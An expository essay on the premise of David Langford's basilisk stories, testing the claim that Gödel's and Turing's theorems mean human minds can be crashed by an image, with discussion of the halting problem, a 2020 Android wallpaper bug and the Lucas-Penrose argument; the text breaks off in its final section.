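# The premise of David Langford's basilisk stories: human minds as exploitable formal systems

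## What do Langford's stories say a killer image is?

In David Langford's fiction, a basilisk is an image that disables or kills the person who sees it. The word comes from a mythical reptile whose glance was deadly. Langford's images do harm because, in his stories, the human mind is a kind of computer that certain pictures can crash. Langford is a Welsh science fiction writer and critic who studied physics at Oxford and worked from 1975 to 1980 as a weapons physicist at Aldermaston, the British nuclear weapons establishment. He has won 29 Hugo Awards, the best-known prize in science fiction, most of them for fan writing. Only one was for a short story, the last of his four basilisk pieces.

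Those pieces came out between 1988 and 2000 and share a world in which a researcher named Vernon Berryman has invented a method for making such pictures. The method is called the Berryman Logical Image Technique (later "Imaging"), and people call the pictures BLITs after it. The characters who try to explain BLITs borrow from mathematical logic, above all from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of proof, and from Alan Turing's work on what computers cannot decide. They also use everyday computing terms, often loosely.

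A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them, so a clerk or a machine could check every step without understanding it. A program hangs when it runs forever without giving an answer, and it crashes when it stops working because it meets a condition it cannot handle. An exploit is an input crafted to use a flaw in a system to make it do something its designer did not intend. A stray keystroke that crashes a program is not an exploit, because nobody crafted it for that purpose. Many exploits don't cause a crash, because the attacker wants the machine to keep working.

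### From the stencil to the school

According to Langford's own list of his writings, *BLIT* appeared in the September/October 1988 issue of the British magazine Interzone. Its main character, Robbo, is a terrorist who sprays a stencilled image called the Parrot on walls in a mostly Asian district. He wears goggles that break up his view, because seeing the image clearly would kill him. The police catch him at the door of a gay pub, and four of them die when they look at the stencil. In his cell, Robbo finds himself idly recalling the fragments and outlines he has often seen through the goggles. He begs for alcohol to cloud his memory, but the police refuse, and he dies when his brain puts the true pattern together.

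Robbo's death is the most informative event in the four pieces about the premise, because he has no picture in front of him when he dies. A flickering light sets off a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy through the eyes, but the Parrot kills Robbo through his memory of distorted scraps of the image. The danger must therefore lie in the pattern as information rather than in the light, contrast or flicker, and enough of the pattern gets through his goggles for his brain to rebuild the rest.

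*What Happened at Cambridge IV* (1990) tells how the Parrot originated. It is the suicide note of its narrator, the deputy director of a secret computer laboratory where Berryman has been working on images that compel the brain's attention. The narrator, who is infatuated with Berryman and desperate for government money, fakes an act of sabotage. The fire-prevention system then seals off the room where Ceri Turner, Berryman's American colleague, is measuring her own unconscious brain activity, and she dies with the recorder running. Berryman studies the recordings and sets out to reproduce what the narrator calls the "electromagnetic signature of death". The narrator learns that he has succeeded when he finds Berryman dead in his chair. Before looking at the screen himself, the narrator posts disks of the image to people on a security watchlist, hoping to start a terrorist movement.

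The third piece, *comp.basilisk FAQ*, has no plot. It is a mock list of frequently asked questions for an internet discussion group, in a world where posting an image file can carry the death penalty. The science journal Nature printed it in December 1999, and Langford revised it in 2006. Basilisks now have catalogue numbers. The Parrot is B-1, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory soon produced B-2, and MIT, "disastrously", produced B-3. Other basilisks sit in two families at symmetrical positions inside the Mandelbrot set, which is a fractal (a shape that shows new detail however far one magnifies it). *BLIT* has a similar episode in which a popular magazine invites its readers to draw a fractal on their home computers and some of them zoom in too far.

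The fractals don't quite fit the idea of a weapon. Nobody designed the Mandelbrot set with human brains in mind, so a picture found there is not an exploit in the strict sense. Either harmful patterns are common enough to appear in any sufficiently intricate shape, or the flaw they trigger is so general that pure mathematics can produce them without anyone intending it, and Langford doesn't say which.

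*Different Kinds of Darkness* (2000) won the 2001 Hugo for best short story, and the online magazine Lightspeed reprinted it in 2012. By the time of this story, terrorists post BLITs in the streets, and one has broken into a BBC studio and shown the Parrot on live television, killing millions. Some parents have let doctors put chips in their children's optic nerves. The chips black out every place where a BLIT might hang, so the children see darkness outside every window. Nobody has told them why. A few of them find a picture in the school photocopier and form a secret club to stare at it. The picture is the Trembler, a milder basilisk that causes convulsions. Some countries use it for riot control.

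Langford is unusually specific about exposure times here. School-leavers see the Trembler for two seconds, under medical supervision. Crowds of adults collapse in convulsions once the image has properly registered. Khalid, the club's founder, increases his viewing time from about eighteen seconds to twenty, and his friend Jonathan goes from eight to nearly eleven. Harry, a newcomer and a borderline epileptic, has a fit at once. When someone pins the Parrot to the school door, the caretaker glances at it and dies before he reaches the floor. Jonathan tears it down, sees it, loses consciousness and wakes up sane. His teacher concludes that practice with the Trembler has worked as "a sort of vaccination process" on a young and flexible mind.

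Even inside the story, one survivor is weak evidence for the teacher's explanation. Jonathan was crumpling the paper as he saw it, and he is also much younger than the caretaker. But the reader is plainly meant to accept the explanation, which makes a basilisk behave more like a poison or an infection than like a contradiction in logic, because its effect grows with exposure, varies from person to person and weakens with training. The children partly see the difficulty. Harry is the best mathematician in the class, and before his initiation the club argues over whether a mathematical brain would resist the picture for longer or succumb sooner because it arrives on his "own wavelength". They decide that one could argue it either way.

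### Who explains the image, and how much they know

In Langford's stories, the experts on basilisks are dead or their work is secret, so none of them explains a basilisk at length. The reader learns the theory from people who know it less directly.

The secret report that interrupts Robbo's story in *BLIT* is the best-placed source because it draws on official access, but it still offers two incompatible guesses. The first is that BLITs are Gödelian "spoilers", or "implicit programs which the human equipment cannot safely run". The second is that seeing a BLIT makes the brain produce "memotoxins", chemicals that kill it. The report cannot settle the question because BLITs keep killing the researchers who might answer it.

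If the spoiler theory is right, the harm depends on how the mind represents things, so any mind organised in the same way should fail on the same input, whatever it is made of. The memotoxin theory requires only a quirk of human biochemistry that a picture happens to trigger. It doesn't depend on Gödel, and it would leave a computer with the same powers of recognition unharmed. It also explains the Trembler and Jonathan more easily, because bodies can build up tolerance to some toxins, and there is no such thing as partial immunity to a proof.

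The deputy director at Cambridge IV gives, in effect, a third account, the one that depends least on logic. In his telling, Berryman first finds images that hold the attention, then adds the recorded activity of a brain as it dies. The picture forces the viewer's brain into a state that another brain has already been in, much as a recording of a yawn might make a listener yawn. This involves nothing unthinkable or paradoxical. The deputy director, who narrates the story, knows the events better than anyone left alive, including that the image got out because he posted it. But he is a poor witness to the science, since he is an administrator, is in love with the man whose work he describes, and is out of his mind by his last pages.

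The explanation in the newsgroup's *comp.basilisk FAQ* is admittedly less informed. Its short answer to how a basilisk works is "we mustn't say". The longer answer paraphrases a popular article that Berryman is supposed to have written for New Scientist in 2001, after which the authorities suppressed his original paper. In this paraphrase, Berryman described the mind as "a formal, deterministic computational system", one whose next state follows by fixed rules from its present state and its input. A variant of Gödel's theorem then predicts that the mind will crash on some thoughts, which it is "physically or logically incapable of thinking". The image presents such a thought in visual form, which the optic nerves "can't help but accept".

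This is the fullest statement of the theory in the four pieces, and it is a summary of a magazine article about a paper nobody is allowed to read. "Physically or logically" combines two different limits, since a thought might be too big for a brain to hold, or it might be impossible under the rules of thinking. It is also unclear how a thought can harm a mind that is unable to have it. The reference to the optic nerves is meant to answer this, because the picture gets in before the mind can intervene, but then the damage presumably happens in the visual system and not in thought. The compiler ends by comparing all this to a stealth virus, but a virus is a program that runs successfully on its host, while a crash happens when something fails to run.

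Mr Whitcutt, the elderly mathematics teacher in *Different Kinds of Darkness*, names Gödel and Turing together. He knew Berryman "slightly". In a hesitant digression from trigonometry, he warns his class that the real mathematics is probably over their heads. He tells them that, on "one way of looking at it", the two men's theorems show that mathematics has booby traps in it, and that every computer, however well made, can be given "certain problems that will crash it". Half the class nod, because their home-made programs crash all the time. Langford's joke points to a real confusion. The children's programs crash because of mistakes that a better programmer would fix, but a theorem about every possible computer would have to concern something that no programmer could fix.

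The later speakers know even the history only as rumour. Whitcutt has heard that Berryman looked at his own pattern by accident. The FAQ's compiler reports a general belief that Berryman and most of the laboratory's staff died. It seems fair to read the theory the same way, as what an intelligent outsider might have picked up rather than a worked-out doctrine that Langford wants to defend.

### Where the idea came from

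Langford has given two slightly different accounts of the basilisk's origin. In a 2012 interview with Andrew Liptak for Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, he traced it to Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book on logic and minds, and to Hofstadter's comparison of Gödel's theorem with a record that destroys the machine playing it. This made him wonder about images "that the human optical software can't process".

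In an earlier magazine article, *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, Langford says the idea also came from reading about the imperfections of pattern-recognition software, which tries to pick out shapes and objects in pictures. He took from Hofstadter the notion of a "logical Trojan Horse" that brings down a system of proof from inside. His reading about software suggested human vision as the target, because vision also relies on complex processing, in its case of a rather poor image at the back of the eye. The two ideas, he writes, "came together in a blaze of implausibility". He imagines an image that crashes the brain's pattern recognition and, through it, the brain's "operating system". The report he invented for *BLIT* calls this "Godelian shock input", meaning data incompatible with the brain's internal representation.

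Langford claims less in that account than Whitcutt does in his lesson. He takes a metaphor from logic and the fact that recognition software makes mistakes, and asks what would follow if the brain made a mistake of that kind with fatal results. He doesn't derive this from a theorem, and his account doesn't require every computer to have a fatal input.

Langford also knew of earlier stories about deadly information, which differ from his own. In Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud* (1957), an alien's knowledge overloads the scientists who try to absorb it. The transmission in Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969) destroys only those clever enough to follow it. William Gibson's hackers die because they have wired their brains to a network. A basilisk needs neither wiring nor much data, and the caretaker at the school door has no time to understand anything. The SF Encyclopedia entry on *Basilisks*,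 which carries Langford's initials, describes the general idea as "a data input which halts or crashes the mind's computational processes". In the same entry, he credits an earlier version to Christopher Cherniak's 1978 story of a coma-inducing "Riddle".

Other novelists soon took up the image, sometimes to make fun of it. A character in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* scares off possible eavesdroppers by announcing that she is about to display the "Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk", a threat that could work whether or not she has one. The heroine of Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* dismisses the "Langford visual hack" as a mere meme, "replicating down the centuries like an old joke". She thinks its only harm is that people waste effort guarding against it in case somebody has made it work. Langford quotes the passage in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* and says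 he really hopes she is right that the images are impossible.

### Four claims in one

Whitcutt gets from Gödel to a dead mathematician in under a minute, and the speed hides how many separate things he has asked his class to believe. Put in order, with the gaps in the other pieces filled from his version, they are these:

1. Every computing system has some input that crashes it.
2. The human mind is a computing system of the kind to which this applies.
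3. Someone can put the crashing input into an image, and the eye and brain cannot refuse it.
4. The same image works on nearly everyone who sees it, and it kills them.

Even if the claims about computers and minds are both true, they establish very little about pictures. They would mean that each mind has at least one input that crashes it, but that input might be a sound, or a chain of reasoning that takes a thousand years to follow, and it might do nothing to anyone else. Everything that makes the Parrot a weapon comes from the claims about images and their victims, which concern eyes and brains and could hold even if Gödel's and Turing's results had no bearing on either. Langford's 1990 story comes close to showing this, since Berryman needs no theorem to build his picture there, only a knack for catching the attention and the recording of a colleague's death.

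## Do Gödel's and Turing's theorems mean that every computer can be crashed?

In the story that Lightspeed reprinted, Mr Whitcutt applies the first claim to "any computer at all". It isn't true that every computer has an input that crashes it, and neither Gödel nor Turing proved it, but each proved something close enough to make the mistake understandable. The book that gave Langford the idea shows most clearly how the mistake arises.

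### The record and the player

In a dialogue in Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the Tortoise tells Achilles about his friend the Crab, who boasts that his new record player can reproduce any sound. The Tortoise gets the design from the manufacturer, works out which sounds would shake the machine to pieces, and makes a record of them called "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1". The Crab plays it and the machine falls apart. He buys a better one, and the Tortoise makes a record that destroys that one too. Only a low-fidelity player is safe, because it is too crude to produce the sounds that would destroy it, which also means it can't reproduce every sound.

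The story is an allegory of Gödel's proof, and its parts correspond like this:

| In the dialogue | In the proof |
|---|---|
| The record player | A formal system |
| The manufacturer's design | The system's axioms and rules |
| A record | A sentence in the system's language |
| Playing a record | Proving a sentence |
| "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1" | The Gödel sentence for that system |
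| The vibration that destroys the player | The contradiction that would follow if the system proved its Gödel sentence |

The "if" in the last row is where the allegory and the mathematics part company, but seeing why takes the proof itself.

### What Gödel proved

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that any formal system meeting three conditions is incomplete, meaning that its language contains sentences the system can neither prove nor disprove. The system must be consistent, so it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Its axioms and proofs must be mechanically checkable. It must also contain a certain amount of whole-number arithmetic, including both addition and multiplication.

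Gödel's incompleteness theorems don't apply to some formal systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the example of whole-number arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which can prove or disprove every sentence it can express. Alfred Tarski showed that the same is true of a standard formal version of Euclidean geometry. In the record-player analogy, these systems are the low-fidelity players, although geometry is not a trivial system.

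Gödel began by turning sentences into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 gets the number 1 and the symbol = gets the number 2. The sentence 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using those numbers as the exponents of successive primes gives a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the sentence. A proof is a list of sentences, so it can have a number too. Whether a given list of sentences proves a given sentence then becomes a question about how two numbers are related, and a system with enough arithmetic can settle each such question.

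Next comes the Gödel sentence, usually called G. For any property of numbers that the system can express, there is a mechanical recipe for building a sentence that the system proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own number has that property. Gödel took the property of being the number of a sentence with no proof. The recipe then yields a sentence G for which the system proves:

*G if and only if the system contains no proof of G.*

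Suppose the system proved G. That proof would have a number, and the system could prove by arithmetic that it was the number of a proof of G. The system would therefore prove that a proof of G exists, which by the equivalence means it would also prove not-G. A consistent system never proves both G and not-G, so it has no proof of G. Since G is equivalent to the statement that the system has no proof of G, G is true.

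Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that the system can't prove not-G either. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for this assumption by using a more elaborate sentence. Where Gödel had used the property of having a proof, Rosser used the property of having a proof with no smaller-numbered proof of the negation. A consistent system can neither prove nor disprove Rosser's sentence. Logicians call such a sentence undecidable in that system.

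G is a very long statement about whole numbers, and its only link to its own unprovability is that it is true exactly when it is unprovable. People often describe it as a sentence that declares itself unprovable, which makes it sound like something that might trap a mind in a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends treating that description with caution.

### An unprovable sentence damages nothing

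In the dialogue, the Crab puts the record on and the player breaks. The equivalent in logic would be a system that proves G and so contradicts itself, but Gödel showed that a consistent system cannot prove G. A better allegory would have a player that cannot play this one record but still plays the rest of the Crab's collection. The system can still prove everything it could prove before anyone wrote down G.

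Mathematicians can add G to the system as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves G in one line but has a new Gödel sentence of its own, just as the Crab's next record player has its own record that destroys it. However often they repeat this, the system stays incomplete and never becomes inconsistent.

A formal system can break in a sense, but only by being inconsistent. In classical logic, one contradiction is enough to prove anything. Given both P and not-P, one can infer "P or Q" from P, where Q is any sentence, and then infer Q from "P or Q" and not-P. An inconsistent classical system therefore proves every sentence in its language, including 0 = 1, and is useless as a guide to what is true. A machine printing out its theorems would still go on printing. Gödel's theorem doesn't cause this failure, since it concerns consistent systems.

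### What Turing proved

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing called his result "quite different" from Gödel's. Gödel had found sentences that a particular system can neither prove nor disprove. Turing showed that no general method can tell, for every formula of standard logic, whether it is provable.

Most people now credit Turing with proving that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. This is called the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" doesn't appear in his paper. His machines are supposed to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no method can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, and the result about halting follows easily from this. Stephen Kleene published a version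 of the now familiar halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

The modern proof is short:

1. Suppose there is a program H, a halting decider, that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program will halt on that input.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the code of a program, it asks H whether that program would halt if given its own code as input. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D halts at once.
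3. Now run D on its own code. If H answers that D will halt, D loops forever. If H answers that D will loop, D halts. H is wrong in both cases, although it was supposed to be always right, so there is no such program as H.

The contradiction shows that H, which was only assumed to exist, cannot exist. D needs a perfect H as one of its parts, so nobody can build this D either. The proof therefore doesn't produce a machine that shakes itself to pieces like the Crab's record player.

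It also doesn't follow that every program has an input that stops it from working. A program that ignores its input, prints a zero and halts will work whatever input it gets. The proof shows that nobody can write a decider that is right about every program, but plenty of programs may still never go wrong.

The teacher also gets the problem backwards. His fatal problems "stop it dead", but in the theory of computation a program normally stops because it has finished, and the difficult programs are the ones that never stop. A program that crashes counts as having halted for the purposes of the halting problem.

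Perhaps he has general-purpose computers in mind, the kind that can run any program. Every such computer does have inputs on which it never finishes, but no theorem is needed to show this, because a program that just repeats itself is enough. Surprisingly, though, there can be no general test for such inputs. Davis's 1958 version of the halting problem is to determine from which starting positions a single given machine will eventually halt. Hamkins and Nenu explain that this is as hard as the general problem if the machine is universal, meaning that it can imitate all the others.

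That is probably the closest the mathematics comes to Langford's laboratories, where researchers know that some inputs are bad but have no safe way to find out which. In the mathematics, though, a bad input is only one that the machine never finishes processing, and someone can interrupt the program and run another.

### Three small machines

Turing describes a machine that works through proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on, and so finds every provable formula sooner or later. Suppose a programmer sets such a machine to work on a consistent system that meets Gödel's conditions, and tells it to stop when it finds either a proof or a disproof of Rosser's sentence. Neither exists, so the program hangs, searching forever even though every step is ordinary checking and none of them goes wrong. On a real computer the proofs would eventually become too long for the memory, and the program might then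 crash, but a long enough search for something that does exist could end in the same way.

Now suppose the programmer adds a limit of 1,000 steps, after which the machine prints "no answer found" and halts. The machine can no longer run forever on any sentence, even an undecidable one, but it will also miss some answers it could have found, such as a proof it would have reached at step 1,001. Ordinary software routinely uses limits like this.

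The third machine has only 10 bits of memory, which record its entire state, including its position in the program. It is closed, so it receives no input while it runs, and deterministic, so each state fixes the next. Ten bits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. If the machine is still running after 1,024 steps, it has passed through 1,025 states, counting the one it started in. At least one state must have occurred twice, so the machine will repeat the same cycle forever. An observer can therefore determine whether it halts by watching it for 1,024 steps. Counting to 1,024 takes 11 bits, so the observer needs one more bit than the machine has.

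So the halting problem for this machine is solvable. Hamkins and Nenu note that repeating loops are the easy part of the halting problem in general, because one can recognise a loop once it occurs. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating themselves, like the unlimited proof search, and these need unlimited memory. A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory is also finite, so in principle the same reasoning applies once someone disconnects it from the keyboard and the network. But the number of its possible states has around 20 billion digits, so waiting for a repeat is impractical.

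### A problem made to measure

A statement close to the teacher's is true. Any program offered as a universal halting decider fails on at least one input built from its own code. Suppose someone presents a real program H as such a decider. A programmer can then build D from H and run D on its own code, and any prediction H makes about D will be wrong. H might instead print "don't know" or run forever without printing anything, but then it hasn't decided the question.

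This is much weaker than a crash. H gives a wrong answer, or no answer, to one question and can then go on to the next. The failure is also specific to H, because D contains H's code, just as the Tortoise's record depended on the manufacturer's design. A different decider may well get D right, so a weapon built the same way might not work on everyone in a crowd.

Computer scientists still find new theorems of this kind. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that an AI system that may answer a question or abstain cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

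The proof builds a test program out of the AI system's own code. The test program takes as input another program and a supposed record of the AI system examining that program. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that the examined program always halts, the test program runs the examined program and then outputs something different from that program's output. Otherwise, the test program stops. If the AI system is accurate, the test program always halts, because it runs only programs that the system has correctly certified as halting.

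But the AI system can never certify the test program. If it did, someone could feed the test program its own code and the record of that certification, and the program's output would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. An accurate system can't give the false answer either, so it has to reply "don't know" or not reply at all. People who trust the system can prove in a few lines that the test program halts, but their proof depends on the assumption that the system is accurate.

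Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit, which applies even to finite machines, although the halting problem can be solved for the 10-bit machine. For any number of steps T, there is a program that doesn't halt within T steps, and people who trust the AI system can prove this in a few lines. With the time limit, the AI system can answer the question too, but only if it runs for almost T steps itself. Otherwise it must answer "don't know".

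Abstaining on the troublesome program does not harm the system. Engineers could train a new version to recognise that program, but the same construction would produce another one for the new version. According to the paper, this is a worst-case result, and such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### How a picture really crashed a phone

Real crashes have more ordinary causes. At the end of May 2020, word spread of a photograph that made some Android phones unusable when their owners set it as wallpaper. It showed a glowing sky over a lake, which 9to5Google later identified as St Mary Lake in Montana. Schneier on Security's *Wallpaper that Crashes Android Phones* (2020) noted that the picture was safe to view on the phone and that the fault didn't seem to be malicious.

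A developer named Davide Bianco explained the cause in Android Authority's *Wallpaper crash explained* (2020). The phone's software calculated the brightness of each point in the wallpaper by adding contributions from its red, green and blue values, then used the total to look up an entry in a table numbered from 0 to 255. The total was never supposed to exceed 255, but the photograph used a wider range of colours than the software expected, and the software always rounded fractions up. To take invented figures, contributions of 100.4, 100.4 and 54.2 add up to exactly 255, but rounding each one up first gives 257, which is outside the table. The program that ran the phone's display treated this error as fatal and shut down. Each time it restarted, it processed the wallpaper and crashed again, so many owners had to wipe their phones.

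This is about as close as a phone can come to a basilisk, but it has nothing to do with Gödel's or Turing's theorems. The photograph was an accident rather than a deliberate exploit. Bianco tried to make one deliberately with image-editing software and failed, because the phone converted his colours to the safe range before they could do any harm.

The flaw was in the program's code, so programmers could fix it. Bianco suggested treating any total above 255 as 255, which worked but made the picture look worse. Other developers replaced the rounding up with normal rounding. Android 11, due out later that year, already converted every wallpaper to the expected colours before doing anything else with it.

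## Is the human mind a system to which the theorems apply?

Ten years before *BLIT*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak published "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), a story in which a riddle puts people into a coma. The riddle is somewhere in a mass of data, and nobody can isolate it because anyone who identifies it falls into the coma. The story's tentative explanation, which Langford quotes in the SF Encyclopedia, is that the riddle is "the Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine". A Turing machine is the idealised computer that Turing described in 1936.

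This is very nearly Langford's premise, that people are computers and Gödel's theorem guarantees them an input they can't survive. But Cherniak's victims have to recognise a riddle, while the caretaker at the school door only has to glance at a picture. In the encyclopedia, Langford calls the explanation in *BLIT* "similar" and doesn't say that he took it from Cherniak. Hofstadter is a link between the two, since he wrote the book Langford names as his source and co-edited *The Mind's I*, the 1981 anthology that reprinted Cherniak's story.

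The phrase "the human Turing machine" presupposes computationalism, the view that the mind is a computation carried out by the brain. Berryman assumes this too. In *Humans, Machines, and Gödel*, a 2020 issue of Studia Semiotyczne, Stanisław Krajewski distinguishes a stronger version of the view, that a computer could work the way the mind works, from a weaker one, which claims only that a computer could produce the same results. Philosophers who use Gödel's theorem against computationalism usually attack the weaker version, but Berryman needs the stronger, because two systems that give the same answers can fail in different ways, as when a dead battery stops a pocket calculator but would not affect an abacus.

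He also needs the mind to be a particular kind of computer. A computer can forecast the weather or run a video game without proving anything, and Gödel's theorem applies to a mind only if the statements it accepts match the theorems of a consistent formal system.

### The same theorem, the opposite conclusion

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines at all. His argument goes like this:

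1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. With enough time and paper, someone could write these down as axioms and rules, so the statements the machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
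4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the person is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning works against any other machine, including the first one with its Gödel sentence added, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas compares this to a game in which his opponent moves first by naming a machine, and Lucas then finds the sentence that defeats it. Turing had already objected that this is a "petty triumph" over one machine at a time. Lucas replies that one at a time is enough, because anyone who thinks a person is a machine must think the person is some particular machine.

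The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and published a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out the new version in seven steps, which amount to this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's powers of reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. F must then be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F.
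3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But F′ adds to F only what she has already assumed, so she is F′ as well, and F′ can prove whatever she can work out.
6. F′ therefore both can and cannot prove its Gödel sentence.
7. That is a contradiction, so neither F nor any other formal system captures her reasoning.

Lucas needs some way to tell that the machine he is given is consistent. Penrose tries to establish its consistency from the mathematician's knowledge of herself.

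Berryman agrees with Lucas that every machine has a weak point, which Lucas calls its "Achilles' heel", but he counts people among the machines. If Lucas is right that people are not machines, Berryman's theory fails. Even if Lucas is wrong, the theory gains very little support, because the weak point is only a sentence that the machine can't prove. Lucas himself admits that the question that stumps the machine is "niggling".

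### Do people know that they are consistent?

Lucas's third step works only if the person knows that the machine is consistent. Gödel's proof shows that the Gödel sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that much itself. If the person is the machine, they must know that their own reasoning is consistent. They cannot prove this from inside, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency.

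The philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas before the 1961 paper appeared. He also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent classical system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so a person would have no advantage over it.

Even expert logicians and mathematicians make mistakes. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, quotes the logician Martin Davis on great logicians who proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent, including J. Barkley Rosser, who had strengthened Gödel's theorem. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and Percy Heawood pointed out the flaw only eleven years later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2018), in *Incompleteness ex machina*, remarks in a comment that mathematicians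 are no more certain than machines would be about the consistency of systems they haven't proved consistent.

Lucas grants that people contradict themselves, but he thinks they do so by mistake, as a machine might malfunction, and correct themselves when they notice. A truly inconsistent machine would assert any statement at all. He also thinks that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all. Penrose likewise sets aside ordinary mistakes and relies on what mathematicians consider "unassailably" true.

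That seems a fair description of how people treat their mistakes, and gives them good reason to trust ordinary arithmetic. But the argument requires them to know that all of their mathematical reasoning is sound. Having to assume something doesn't make it true, and Kempe's proof presumably seemed beyond doubt in 1885. David Chalmers, whose summary the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, considers this the weakest point of Penrose's new version too. He argues that claiming to know one's own soundness is enough to produce a contradiction.

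Most logicians now reject Lucas's and Penrose's arguments. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) builds a formal framework for truth, proof and an idealised mind. Earlier results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that no argument within this framework can establish that the mind outdoes every machine. Koellner concludes that Lucas's argument and the first version of Penrose's both fail, and deals with Penrose's 1994 version in a sequel. In *Studia Semiotyczne*, Krajewski proves that anyone who applied Lucas's method systematically would become inconsistent.

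But the failure of an argument against computationalism is not evidence that computationalism is true. Berryman may still assume that minds are machines, but he gives no reason to believe it.

### Sentences aimed at people

If Berryman were right about Gödel sentences, a human version of one ought to be dangerous. Philosophers have been writing candidates for decades. C. H. Whiteley, who thought that Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", replied to it in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). The example that now bears his name is:

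*Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula.*

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence," he contradicts himself. If he doesn't assert it, so as to stay consistent, the sentence is true, and everyone else can consistently state a truth that he can't. So Lucas seems to have the same kind of gap that he finds in machines.

The parallel is loose because the sentence depends on ordinary notions of "can" and "assert", while a Gödel sentence is a statement of arithmetic. Hofstadter used the example against Lucas in *The Mind's I*, and other philosophers defended him. The sentence fails as a weapon, though, because Lucas could read it, see the trap and decline to assert it. Decades later, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) was still explaining why he had based his case on Gödel's theorem and not on Turing's.

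The liar paradox is the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. It isn't aimed at anyone in particular. Anyone trying to decide whether it is true may repeat the reasoning a few times, but people soon notice the loop and stop.

*Why Can the Brain (and Not a Computer) Make Sense of the Liar Paradox?* (Fraser, Solé and De las Cuevas, 2021) offers an explanation of how people can think about the sentence "This sentence is false" without getting stuck. Its model divides the relevant part of the brain into two connected modules, one for conscious experience and one for cognitive work such as language and inference. The cognitive module takes the sentence as true and infers that it is false. That conclusion enters experience and becomes the starting point for the next inference, that the sentence is true. In this model, the brain holds the two verdicts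 one after the other, so it never has to be in two incompatible states at once. The cycle ends because brain activity is metastable, meaning it doesn't stay locked in one pattern, and because new stimuli interrupt it.

This model is theoretical, and its contrast between people and computers is too sharp. Fraser and colleagues think a computer facing the paradox gets caught in an endless loop. A program that kept re-evaluating the sentence would loop forever, but the programmer could give it a step limit or have it print "paradox" when the verdict changed for the second time. The model is more useful as a suggestion about what stops the loop in people, and it doesn't require them to have any special immunity to logic.

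The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a more troubling sentence, which in everyday language is "I do not know this sentence". If a reader knew it, it would be true, because nobody can know something false, and so the reader would not know it. This is a contradiction, so the reader doesn't know it, which makes it true. But the reader has just proved it, and people normally come to know what they prove. Philosophers call this the Knower paradox.

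In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz constructs a paradox in the language of arithmetic with an added symbol for knowledge. He thinks it reveals a subtle inconsistency in the concept of mathematical knowledge. Lucas's argument makes much the same assumptions about what people can know by following a proof, so Schwarz thinks nobody should rely on the argument.

A contradiction built into the way people think sounds like what Berryman was looking for. The visible effect on Schwarz's readers was that they discussed it in the comments into April 2026. One commenter suggested that the formal version might be too long and complicated for a person to grasp, and Schwarz replied that the puzzle would return for cleverer beings. But a person who reads a sentence too long to grasp only loses track of it, as people often do with long sentences.

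### Contradictions, tiredness and breathing

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to real human thinking, because it would apply only if people never made mistakes and reasoned solely by formal rules. He cites experiments in which a third of the participants misjudged a magnitude by about 30,000 per cent.

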